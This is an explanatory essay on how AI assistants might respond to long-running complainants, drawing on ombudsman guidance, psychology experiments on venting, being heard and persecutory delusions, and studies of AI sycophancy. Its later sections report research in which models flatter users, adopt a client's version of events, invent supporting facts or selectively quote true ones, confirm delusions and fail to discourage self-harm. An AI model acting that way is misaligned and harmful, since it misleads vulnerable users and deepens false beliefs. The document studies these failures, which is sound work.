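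When nobody else replies to a complainant, they may place their hopes in an AI assistant, which has no colleague to share the case with. Each new conversation with the assistant can also be like ringing a different officer who hasn't read the file.

The assistant could help the user keep one dated summary of the dispute, including the decisions that went against them, and ask to see it at the start of each session. Reducing the dependence requires other people, so the assistant might suggest a legal advice centre, a union representative or a friend willing to read the final letter. The manual's warning about pointless referrals also applies, so the assistant should say what whoever it suggests could do.

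### How good the evidence is

The evidence for these methods is mainly professional experience. The ombudsmen piloted the approach for a year, and the New South Wales office later held focus groups with about 180 staff from 80 public organisations. The office reports that all of them confirmed the framework was a primary tool for responding to unreasonable conduct. This is good evidence that staff find the framework useful, but the groups didn't include complainants, and the office doesn't report a comparison with organisations that used other methods.

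The office also assures staff that using the strategies will leave the people involved no worse off, even if the strategies don't work, but it cites no trial or follow-up to support this. A restriction could well leave someone worse off if it cuts off a sound complaint or removes their last regular contact. Some of the advice, such as never letting someone vent for more than five minutes, looks like a rule of thumb.

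Better evidence supports the general idea that people accept bad news more readily when they consider the process fair. Wheeler cites research on this, including a review of 25 years of studies. But the NSW Ombudsman says this idea does not hold for everyone, and the exceptions it describes are the people the manual is about.

In one of the manual's cases, a man complained to an ombudsman four times in a year about his local council and sent the office more than 100 emails. The office found no wrongdoing and asked him to write less. When he refused, it blocked his address, so he began using new ones. The NSW Ombudsman reports that the office blocked almost 90 of his emails. The block presumably saved staff time, but it didn't persuade him to stop.

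### Whether such policies can hide a bad decision

An organisation that has made a mistake could use a conduct policy to avoid hearing about it. The same organisation usually decides whether the complaint has merit, whether an argument is unreasonable and whether a letter contains anything new. A rule that reopens a case only for new evidence works badly when the organisation holds that evidence. The subpostmasters could not see the error logs, so they could have failed all three tests.

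The NSW Ombudsman tells organisations to use policies for restricting complainants sparingly, and never as a quick way to deal with someone annoying. It also says that organisations sometimes provoke the complainant's conduct, in which case they should fix the problem and apologise. Under its model policy, a senior manager decides on restrictions and tries to keep at least one line of communication open. The complainant gets one appeal to a senior person who was not involved, and can then go to an outside body such as the ombudsman. Organisations should presume that a restriction will end unless there is a clear need to continue it.

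A case from Victoria shows why time limits and outside review matter. In April 2009 a city council banned a man from every building it owned, occupied or managed "until further notice". He had several psychiatric conditions and hearing loss, had made thousands of complaints since 1998, and had used language that staff found threatening and offensive. In 2012 the council refused to review the ban, which lasted until October 2014. A tribunal found no evidence that he posed a physical danger. It ruled that the ban was disability discrimination, because the council could have protected people in less restrictive ways, and ordered the council to pay him $14,000.

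The tribunal could correct the ban, but it wasn't deciding whether his complaints were sound. Most of the safeguards likewise protect a person's access to the organisation but don't require anyone outside it to re-examine the original decision. An outside ombudsman might do that, but it may decline or have already closed the case. The audit in the Commonwealth's third case comes closer, because someone senior re-examines all the complaints. It would be a stronger safeguard if that person came from another organisation.

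### What an assistant can borrow

An assistant can be as clear as a good ombudsman about what each body can and can't do. It can separate the issues and give reasons for its view of each. It can apply the review test to a draft before the user sends it. If the woman with the stopped benefit wants to write again, the assistant can check whether her letter identifies an error in the decision or adds evidence. If it does neither, the assistant can tell her that the office will probably file it without replying. If she has found a payment record that the department never saw, the letter should begin with that.

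The assistant can also set limits, such as declining to write threats or a tenth version of the same appeal. It should explain why and say what it will still help with, so that the user doesn't mistake the limit for another unexplained silence.

One part of the NSW Ombudsman's manual would be dangerous for an AI assistant to copy. Among unreasonable demands, the Ombudsman lists threats of self-harm and pleas that the person has nowhere else to go as forms of emotional manipulation, and advises staff not to respond with empathy when someone is being manipulative. Elsewhere, the Ombudsman tells staff to take every threat seriously, including threats of self-harm. But someone who has only an assistant to listen to them may be telling the truth when they say they have nowhere else to go. The assistant should believe that this is how things look to them and ask whether they are safe.

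An ombudsman's refusal has authority because the ombudsman can investigate, decide and close a complaint. An AI assistant doesn't have these powers. It can only say that a claim looks weak based on the user's papers, or that an office has closed the case. If it declines to draft another letter, that doesn't affect whether the department's decision was right.

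## Experiments on venting, being heard and changing a fixed belief

An AI assistant can't reopen a complaint, but it can affect how angry the person stays and how firmly they hold their beliefs about what happened. Psychologists have studied both in experiments with human listeners and therapists. Unlike the ombudsmen's methods, these experiments have comparison groups.

### Venting and rumination

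Catharsis theory is the popular idea that anger builds up and that venting it makes people less angry. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) tested this idea on 600 American college students. Each student wrote a paragraph about abortion and got it back with terrible marks and a handwritten note calling it one of the worst essays the reader had seen. The marks and note supposedly came from another student, who did not exist.

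Bushman then assigned the students at random to three groups of 200. One group hit a punching bag while thinking about the critic, with a photograph of the supposed critic on a screen. Another group hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The third sat quietly for two minutes. All the students rated their anger on a scale from 15 to 75 and played a game in which they could blast the critic with loud noise.

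The students who thought about the critic were the angriest, with an average score of 29.8, compared with 27.3 for those who thought about fitness and 26.3 for those who just sat. The first group also blasted the critic harder than the group that sat quietly. These differences were small, at about 0.3 of a standard deviation, so Bushman's comparison of venting to putting out a fire with gasoline overstates the effect.

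The fitness group hit the bag more often than the angry group (128 times on average, against 112) and still felt less angry. So the students' anger seems to have depended more on what they were thinking about than on how much energy they used. But no group sat quietly and thought about the critic, so the experiment can't show whether the hitting itself had any effect.

Bushman also describes a 1998 experiment by Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema whose task is closer to writing a complaint. Students read about a professor who treated a student unfairly and imagined being that student. Some then wrote about their own feelings and thoughts, while others wrote about dull subjects such as the layout of the local post office. After 20 minutes, those who wrote about their feelings and thoughts were angrier. Dwelling on a bad mood in this way is called rumination.

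Rumination kept Bushman's students angry even though they believed their anger was justified. It would probably do the same to someone whose complaint is sound.

The wider evidence suggests that physical venting is mostly useless rather than harmful. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as deep breathing, muscle relaxation and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that rouse the body made no difference overall, although jogging raised anger and ball sports lowered it. Punching or kicking an object had no clear effect.

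The result for calming activities also needs some caution. Among participants the researchers had provoked, the reduction was only 0.22, and the confidence interval just included zero. Kjærvik and Bushman nevertheless write that calming down worked even for provoked people. The benefit also appeared mainly when participants rated their own anger, and almost disappeared when other people rated it.

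Calming exercises delivered by a digital device reduced anger by 0.40, so an assistant could reasonably offer one. But someone who asks for help with an appeal and gets a breathing exercise may well feel dismissed. The assistant might do better to write the draft and, if the deadline allows, suggest waiting until morning to send it.

None of the activities in the review consisted of talking to a listener, which is the main thing people do with an AI assistant.

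### Sympathy compared with a different view

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, studied talking about a distressing experience. Psychology students in Belgium each brought someone close to them, usually a friend, making 89 pairs. The companion watched a distressing film of nine and a half minutes about children forced into prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes.

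The researchers had secretly told the students how to respond. Some were to be warm and understanding, and others emotionally neutral. Half of each group also had to offer a more positive view of the film, which the researchers call reframing. These students were to say that the friend's feelings were normal, then mention, for example, that such pictures had led to tougher laws and the closure of the cattle markets in the film. The other half gave no opinion. Two days later, the friends watched the film again.

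| How the student responded | Upset after the talk (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | Felt the talk had helped (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy only | 7.6 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Reframing only | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Both | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Neither | 6.7 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Sympathy made people slightly more upset at first and made no difference to how upset they were after two days. Reframing made them less upset both times. People who received sympathy felt closer to the student and less lonely straight after the talk, but these benefits were gone two days later. They also tended to say the talk had helped them, although that difference was not quite statistically significant.

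A person can evidently feel helped by a conversation that leaves the original distress unchanged. Nils and Rimé think so many people believe in venting because they mistake the comfort of having company for recovery from the event. When the comfort wears off, they need to talk again.

In their explanation, a memory keeps hurting while the person still has a goal that was blocked, still holds an expectation about the world that proved wrong, or still interprets the event as they did on the first day. Telling the story again in the same way changes none of these. A long-term complainant's goal also remains blocked, because the benefit is still stopped or the insurer still hasn't paid.

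An earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues (2004) supports the same conclusion. People watched an upsetting film, then either talked to a listener who supported their view, talked to one who questioned it, talked alone, or did not talk. Only those whose listener questioned their view recovered better than those who did not talk.

Reframing a film is much easier than reframing an injury. Nobody in the film had wronged the viewers, and the students had real good news to report about what happened afterwards. Someone who has lost a house may have no such news, and "look on the bright side" could sound like the insurer's letters. Nils and Rimé also suggest offering sympathy first and reframing later, because soon after an event people usually want comfort and resist a new perspective. Three years into a dispute should be late enough for reframing, but some complainants have become less open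 to another view by then.

### Being heard by the person who decides

A complainant usually wants to speak to whoever has power over the outcome. Researchers who study procedural justice, or how fair people think a decision-making process is, call the opportunity to do this "voice". People generally consider a procedure fairer when they have a voice. One explanation is that they expect their words to change the result.

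*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) showed that influence over the outcome can't be the only reason people value a hearing. An experimenter set students a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the target, some only after the decision was final, and some not at all. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. The usual interpretation is that people take a hearing as a sign that they count.

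*Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, found that having the chance to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, while actually speaking did not. This suggests that keeping a complaint office open has some value even when few people use it.

Robert Folger had found a contrary result in 1977, in *Distributive and Procedural Justice*. Participants did a job for which someone else repeatedly divided the pay, always giving them too little. Some could tell that person what they thought of the split. When their share gradually improved, having a voice made them more satisfied. When it stayed just as low, those who had spoken tended to feel worse treated than those who had not. This became known as the frustration effect: people who speak up begin to expect it to help, and each time nothing changes, they see that it made no difference.

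Later work by Folger and colleagues suggested that having a voice was most likely to backfire when participants learned that someone else in their position agreed the outcome was unfair.

The two effects seem to occur in different situations. A hearing should help when there is only one decision, the decision-maker seems neutral and the person believes that somebody considered what they said. It should backfire when refusals keep coming, the invitation to comment looks like a formality, or the decision-maker has something to protect. Most people who have complained for years are in the second situation. The woman whose benefit stopped may well get the same answer from an internal review, and a fourth reply saying "we have carefully considered your comments" could be worse than no reply.

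Both kinds of experiment concern speaking to the decision-maker. An assistant can listen for hours, but it didn't stop the benefit and can't restore it. Nobody seems to have tested whether talking to someone who had no part in the decision makes an official refusal feel fairer, and there is little reason to expect that it would. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's motivation to speak varied with the characteristics of the authority who would hear the grievance, so one listener probably can't simply replace another.

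An assistant may therefore be more useful if it helps the person get one proper hearing than if it offers to listen to the complaint itself. This could mean asking the office for a phone call in which a named officer explains the decision.

### The Feeling Safe trial

None of these experiments examined beliefs held for years. The strongest evidence on such beliefs comes from treatment for persecutory delusions, in which a person is convinced without good grounds that others intend to harm them. For *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (2021), Freeman, Emsley and colleagues recruited 130 patients from mental health services in southern and central England. All had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months, and on average they were about 87% certain of it.

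The researchers randomly assigned 64 patients to the Feeling Safe Programme and 66 to befriending. The same nine clinical psychologists provided both, so differences between therapists could not explain the result. Each treatment lasted six months.

Feeling Safe assumes that worry, poor sleep, low self-confidence and avoidance keep a delusion going. Patients chose which of these problems to work on, usually one at a time. In the last stage, they went into situations they feared without their usual precautions to find out whether they were safe. A patient who believed the neighbours were planning an attack might walk past their door without checking over his shoulder.

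The programme also offered a module on reasoning, but only one patient completed it. Fifty-six worked on feeling safe, 32 on self-confidence, 28 on worry and 20 on sleep. The therapists rarely had to debate the belief directly, which fits the advice clinicians give about querulous patients.

In befriending, the psychologist tried to respond as a good friend would. The psychologist and patient talked mostly about everyday, unthreatening subjects and the patient's interests. The psychologist was warm and didn't contradict the patient, who could still bring up their fears.

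| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average certainty at the start | 87% | 86% |
| After six months | 49% | 60% |
| After twelve months | 50% | 59% |
| More doubtful than certain at six months | 32 of 63 | 22 of 63 |
| Severity of the delusion at least halved at six months | 21 of 61 | 9 of 62 |

After adjustment for differences at the start, Feeling Safe reduced patients' certainty by about 11 points more than befriending did (confidence interval 2 to 20). At twelve months the gap was about 8 points and no longer statistically significant, though the advantage in overall severity remained. Anger also fell more with Feeling Safe at six months, but not at twelve. Patients who were angry at the start did not benefit less from the therapy, which is encouraging for anyone trying to help an angry complainant.

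Freeman and colleagues describe the effect on certainty as large, at 0.86 of a standard deviation. That figure divides an 11-point difference by the spread of scores at the start, which was narrow because the trial only admitted people who were at least 60% certain. Divided by the much wider spread at six months, the same difference is roughly a third of a standard deviation, so whether the effect counts as large depends on which spread is used. Feeling Safe patients also had nearly five hours more therapy on average, as well as texts and calls between sessions. The programme still seems to work better than befriending.

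The befriended patients also improved, by 27 points, without anyone trying to change their minds. Befriending probably didn't cause all of that improvement. The trial had no untreated group, almost everyone was taking antipsychotic medication, and people selected for being very certain tend to be less certain when asked again. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that friendly company hardens a delusion.

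A later analysis of data from the same trial suggests that befriending may suit some people better than Feeling Safe. Jenner, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, sorted the Feeling Safe patients into four groups by how their certainty changed from session to session. They then used three measures from the start of treatment to estimate which group each befriended patient would have fallen into. Patients in one group began almost completely certain. Their certainty fell from 98% to 91% with Feeling Safe and from 99% to 76% with befriending.

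This comparison is probably biased towards befriending. The Feeling Safe patients were in that group partly because they had failed to improve, whereas the researchers placed the befriended patients there on their initial answers alone, so some of them might have done well with Feeling Safe too. The groups also had only 14 and 15 people. Jenner and colleagues present the result as an idea to test, and propose a trial that starts with befriending and moves on to Feeling Safe. That seems sensible for people who are too certain to discuss their belief at all.

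### Embitterment after an injustice

Many people in long disputes aren't deluded, and their main problem may be bitterness. In 2003 the German psychiatrist Michael Linden proposed a diagnosis for the severe form, post-traumatic embitterment disorder. It follows a single event, such as a dismissal or a divorce, that isn't life-threatening but that the person experiences as deeply unjust. Afterwards they feel bitter and helpless, keep thinking about the event, avoid reminders of it, and may imagine revenge. They can often still enjoy themselves when distracted, which helps distinguish the condition from depression. The main diagnostic manuals do not list it as a separate disorder.

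Linden thinks such an event does harm by violating a belief the person has built their life on, for example that employers return loyalty. This resembles the broken expectations in Nils and Rimé's account. It would also explain why modest compensation so often fails to help, since the money doesn't restore the belief.

His treatment is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy called wisdom therapy. Patients practise on invented problems with no good solution, such as an unfair dismissal, and describe how each person involved might see the situation, including the one who caused the harm. Later they apply the same skills to their own case. They don't have to agree that what happened to them was fair.

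The evidence for this treatment is thin and comes mainly from small studies that Linden's own group ran with hospital patients. The group reported improvements, but these may partly reflect the hospital stay, which also takes people away from the dispute and gives them other kinds of help. Even so, an assistant could borrow the method's first step, which is to consider somebody else's problem, by asking what the user would advise a friend who had received the same letter.

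### What a purely sympathetic listener would probably do

Suppose the woman whose benefit was stopped tells an assistant about it every evening, and the assistant replies only with understanding. Nils and Rimé's results suggest that she would feel less alone for a while and would probably say the conversations helped. But the decision would upset her as much as before, and she would want to talk again. A developer who judged the assistant by her ratings, or by how often she came back, would think it was doing well.

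It is less clear whether the talks would make her worse over time. Bushman's experiment lasted a few minutes and raised anger only slightly, and nobody knows whether such effects add up over hundreds of evenings. Psychologists call it "co-rumination" when friends keep going over the same problems together. Studies link it both to closer friendships and to depression, but most can't show whether the co-rumination came first.

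The risk is greater if the assistant also judges the decision when it sympathizes. If it tells her the refusal was outrageous, it plays the same role as the agreeing peer in Folger's later experiments. If she then appeals and loses, she may feel worse than if she had heard no opinion. The assistant can say that losing the payment must be hard, which is true whoever was right.

Befriending patients improved even though they got plenty of sympathy, probably because they talked about other things and so had a regular break from their fears. A listener who sympathises about the complaint every evening doesn't provide that break. Asking the woman about her sister or her garden may therefore help her more than further sympathy. But befriending also involved about 16 sessions with a skilled psychologist, often in person, and an assistant shouldn't assume that its own small talk would have the same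 effect.

Offering an accurate new perspective should help more than sympathy alone. The woman may have read the ombudsman's refusal as a finding that she lied. If the letter says the complaint arrived too late, the assistant can point out that nobody decided whether she was telling the truth. She can check this for herself, and she can accept it without feeling any better about the department.

All of these predictions apply findings to people very different from those studied. Bushman's students were angry with a stranger over an essay, and they could go home and forget it. The friends in Belgium had lost nothing. Long-term complainants have rehearsed their story for years, have often lost money or relationships over it, and may still be waiting for a reply. Rumination might affect them more because they have practised it for so long, or less because another retelling adds little.

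The Feeling Safe patients were closer to querulous people in that they had fixed beliefs and real distress. But 61% had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and only four of the 130 had delusional disorder, the diagnosis nearest to querulousness. The trial also excluded people in forensic services, where Mullen and Lester saw their patients. Everyone in it had agreed to psychological treatment, which querulous people seldom do at first.

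Another difference would matter even with the right patients. Feeling Safe assumes that the danger isn't real, so a patient who drops a precaution should find that nothing happens, but a complaint may be true. The nearest equivalent of walking past the neighbours' door is asking the department for the record it relied on, and that record might show that the complainant was right.

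## Experiments on assistants that agree with or correct their users

The experiments on venting and befriending used only human listeners. In other experiments, the listener was an AI assistant, and several of these tested the main worry about having only one listener, which is that it will simply agree. Most participants discussed a quarrel with someone they knew, a practical decision or a belief about public events, not a complaint an institution had closed.

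### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 AI models endorse a user's actions. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model labelled the replies to the first two sets. The endorsement rate is the share of replies that explicitly endorsed the user's action, out of those that explicitly endorsed or rejected it.

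Reddit users and professional columnists provided the human baseline for the advice requests, endorsing the person's action 39% of the time. In the final version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title, the models' average is 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts and sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes. The headline claim that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do seems to be an average of 48, 47 and 51. On ordinary advice requests, the models' rate was more than twice the human one.

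The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose only posts that the forum had condemned, which fixes the human rate at zero, and made the models answer with one of two verdicts. A model answering at random would have scored about 50%. The advice result is stronger evidence, although a typical model gave only 885 replies explicit enough to count. The tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

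A cleaner test for bias keeps the dispute the same and changes only which side the user claims. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test of GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The models received two accounts, one labelled as the user's and the other as the opponent's, and had to pick a side. GPT-4.1's support for a position rose by an average of 9.34 logits (units of log odds) when it became the user's own, equivalent to multiplying the odds by more than 10,000. Qwen's support rose by 16.10 logits. A model that shows no bias on average could still favour some users and be unfair to others.

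*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how models judged the same content when it came from the user and when it came from an unnamed third party. The models sometimes softened their criticism of the user, but more often they left it out. They opposed the user even less when they had information about the user's emotional state. Someone who tells an assistant how badly three years of letters have affected them may therefore hear the least about the weak points in their case.

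*DLawBench* (2026), a test built on multi-turn legal consultations, found that models adopt the client's version of events as the premise of their analysis, or invent legal support for it. This bias can be hard to see because the result looks like competent legal work. A lawyer might notice that the model never checked the premise, but a self-represented litigant may not.

One precaution is to label the two accounts "Party A" and "Party B" and ask which is stronger, without saying which party is the user. This requires an account from the other side, which in a closed complaint will usually be the letter explaining the refusal.

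### What one agreeable conversation does

Cheng and colleagues also tested how agreement affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes where the forum had sided against the poster. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

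The figures below show how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, after approval than after disapproval.

| | First scenario experiment (804 people) | Second scenario experiment (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had a view of the conflict. In the scenario experiments, participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

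People trusted the approving assistant 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective or fair. In the second scenario experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants thought less of the reply if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments had no neutral assistant. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving assistant making people doubt themselves rather than the approving one making them more certain.

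A follow-up suggests that this matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in 1,099 people. Discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as believing you are right, so both results can hold. But the harm from agreement is probably smaller than the table suggests.

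It is also unclear what would count as harm in a long-running complaint. An apology is often a good outcome between friends, but a woman whose benefit a department wrongly stopped has nothing to apologise for, and growing more certain of this makes her more accurate. In the live chats, nobody checked who had been right. For her, the closest equivalent to repairing a relationship might be accepting a fair offer, or considering that the official who refused her had followed a rule and bore her no ill will. No one has tested whether an agreeable assistant makes people less likely to do either.

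### How agreement can mislead a careful person

People usually blame chatbot-fed delusions on sycophancy, but that alone doesn't explain how agreement turns a suspicion into a firm belief. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, offer an explanation in which the user need not be careless or irrational. They built a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but misjudges where it comes from. The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether a department made an honest mistake or acted in bad faith. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

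1. The user states one of the two views. The more strongly she believes a view, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot privately draws some facts that bear on the question.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the view the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
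4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were impartial, and the next round begins.

If a few of the chatbot's early replies favour bad faith as an explanation, she becomes more likely to say she suspects it, and the chatbot then supplies more support for it, even though it has no aim of convincing her of anything in particular.

In the simulations, the user began undecided, and the chatbot had two facts to choose from in each round. Each fact had a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. Each reply therefore multiplied or divided the user's odds by 1.5, and she needed 12 more replies on one side than on the other to become 99% certain. Chandra and colleagues defined a catastrophic spiral as the user becoming 99% certain of the false claim within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never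 flattered to one that always did.

Users almost never spiraled into certainty about a falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered them. The rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Invented facts caused more spirals when they flattered the user's views than when they were unrelated to them, so the flattering feedback did harm of its own.

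A smaller example shows the mistake in the user's reasoning. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that officials are plotting against him. He describes his evidence to an assistant on three occasions, and it agrees each time. Bayes' rule gives his new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the plot is real ÷ chance of agreement if it is not)

His starting odds that there is a plot are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If he thinks the assistant is three times as likely to agree when a plot is real, he multiplies those odds by 3 each time it agrees. But if the assistant in fact agrees 90% of the time when there is a plot and 80% of the time when there isn't, he should multiply by only 1.125.

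| Times the assistant has agreed | His belief if he counts each agreement as threefold evidence | His belief if he allows for how readily it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 22% |
| 2 | 69% | 24% |
| 3 | 87% | 26% |

Even 26% is too high if the three conversations covered the same papers, because the second and third answers then add little to the first. Disagreement from the same assistant would be much more informative. It disagrees 10% of the time when the plot is real and 20% when it isn't, so one disagreement would halve his odds, lowering the probability from 20% to 11%. He would need about six agreements to offset it.

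Chandra and colleagues then tried a chatbot that could only report true facts. This reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report. With two facts to choose from, at least one supports the false claim 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. An assistant working from a complaint file could likewise quote accurately from the three letters that show delay and leave out the one that explains the decision.

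The model is theoretical and assumes that the user learns about the question only from the chatbot. That is unrealistic for most people, but less so for someone whose only remaining listener is an assistant. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical analysis of real chat logs, offers some support. It found that mutual influence between users and chatbots fitted the logs better than influence in only one direction.

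### Whether people can allow for flattery

Another version of the model represents a user who has been told about sycophancy. She knows the chatbot may be flattering her and works out how much as she goes along. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped believing it. A chatbot that flattered using only true facts misled this informed user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

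In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o for eight turns about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure of being right and about as unwilling to make amends. A small benefit remains possible, because the results for how sure people were of being right don't quite rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter.

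The best evidence against the gloomier predictions comes from an economics experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing an investment, forecasting a share price or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either after chatting with an AI or without doing so. The AI was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. They would have ended up further apart if the AI had strengthened their leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

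Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the arguments and discounted the flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less, which fits that explanation. When the researchers instructed the AI to be even more sycophantic, the benefit almost disappeared, but people did not become more extreme than those who had no chat.

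The results suggest that an agreeable assistant can still help if it also mentions what the user has overlooked. But the participants had only just learned of the problem and had little to lose by changing their minds. A complainant who has spent years and most of their savings on one interpretation of events may give a counterargument less weight. And in a personal dispute, the assistant may have no counterarguments to offer unless the user uploads the other side's letters.

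### Simulated users and replayed conversations

Researchers can't ethically encourage a person's delusion to see what happens, so they often test assistants on simulated users. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 characters based on real reports of delusions that chatbots had reinforced. A separate AI model played each character in 16-turn conversations, growing more distressed and finally speaking of self-harm or harming others. Each conversation had a matching version with the same distress but no delusion.

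GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. The open model Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61%. The weaker models were also much less likely to suggest professional or other help when the distress came with a delusion. They recognised distress about as often in both versions, but in the worst case they acted on it 4.5 times less often in the version with the delusion.

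The failures were associated with assistants gradually accepting the user's premises, not with sympathy for the user's feelings. An assistant can therefore sympathise over the last refusal, provided it doesn't accept that the ombudsman is part of a conspiracy.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, most of it with GPT-4o, and had newer models write the next reply at each point. The original chatbots had shown delusion-promoting behaviour in 86% of the replies examined, partly because the researchers had looked for bad examples. The rate was 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% for GPT-4o when they ran it again, and 16% for GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models were not always better. The AI judge that scored the replies had agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, so small differences between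 models mean little.

Every additional 100 messages of conversation history raised GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points. In one comparison, failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41% when the model received another 350 messages. Starting a new session from a dated summary of the dispute would avoid building up such a history.

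Neither test closely resembles a long-running complaint. The simulated characters believed that the AI was sentient, depended on it emotionally or thought they had a spiritual mission, but none believed that an agency was persecuting them. Many of the real users also had delusions about sentient chatbots or grand scientific theories. Dohnány and colleagues did simulate paranoia, but with an older, smaller model playing both user and assistant. The simulated users may also be unrealistic. *AI Psychosis* (2026) modelled its users on people's Reddit posts because it lacked records of how the same people talked to an assistant.

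The tests also included no claims that sounded delusional but were true, so a model that wrongly dismisses true complaints could still have got an excellent score by rejecting every strange claim. Aquilina and colleagues found that asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not stop it confirming delusions, but asking it to assess whether the user was deluded and then plan its reply did help. Given Gustl Mollath's letters, a model instructed this way might have politely suggested that he see a doctor. A fairer test would mix true and false accusations and check whether the assistant asked for the same kind of evidence in each case.

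### When an assistant corrects a belief

Assistants can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The conversations did not reduce belief in real conspiracies. A fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

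Psychologists had often thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would not shift them. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports variations on the experiment designed to find out why it worked. The effect survived when the AI admitted that it was trying to persuade, when it was told to inform rather than persuade, and when its replies were half as long. Even a single tailored message worked. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially. Larger changes of mind were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

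This seems to contradict the psychiatrists Mullen and Lester, who warn that confronting querulous patients about their beliefs tends to entrench those beliefs, but the people in the study were different. They had agreed to discuss their theory, and someone who believes the moon landings were faked can change their mind without having to admit that they wasted their savings. A querulous patient may have lost a marriage over the belief and may see anyone who questions it as an enemy.

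An AI model has learned a great deal about the moon landings from published sources, but its only evidence about one woman's benefit claim is what she gives it. If it argued confidently that the department had acted properly, it would be guessing. It can still correct points that she can check, such as the meaning of a legal term or the wording of a letter she has uploaded.

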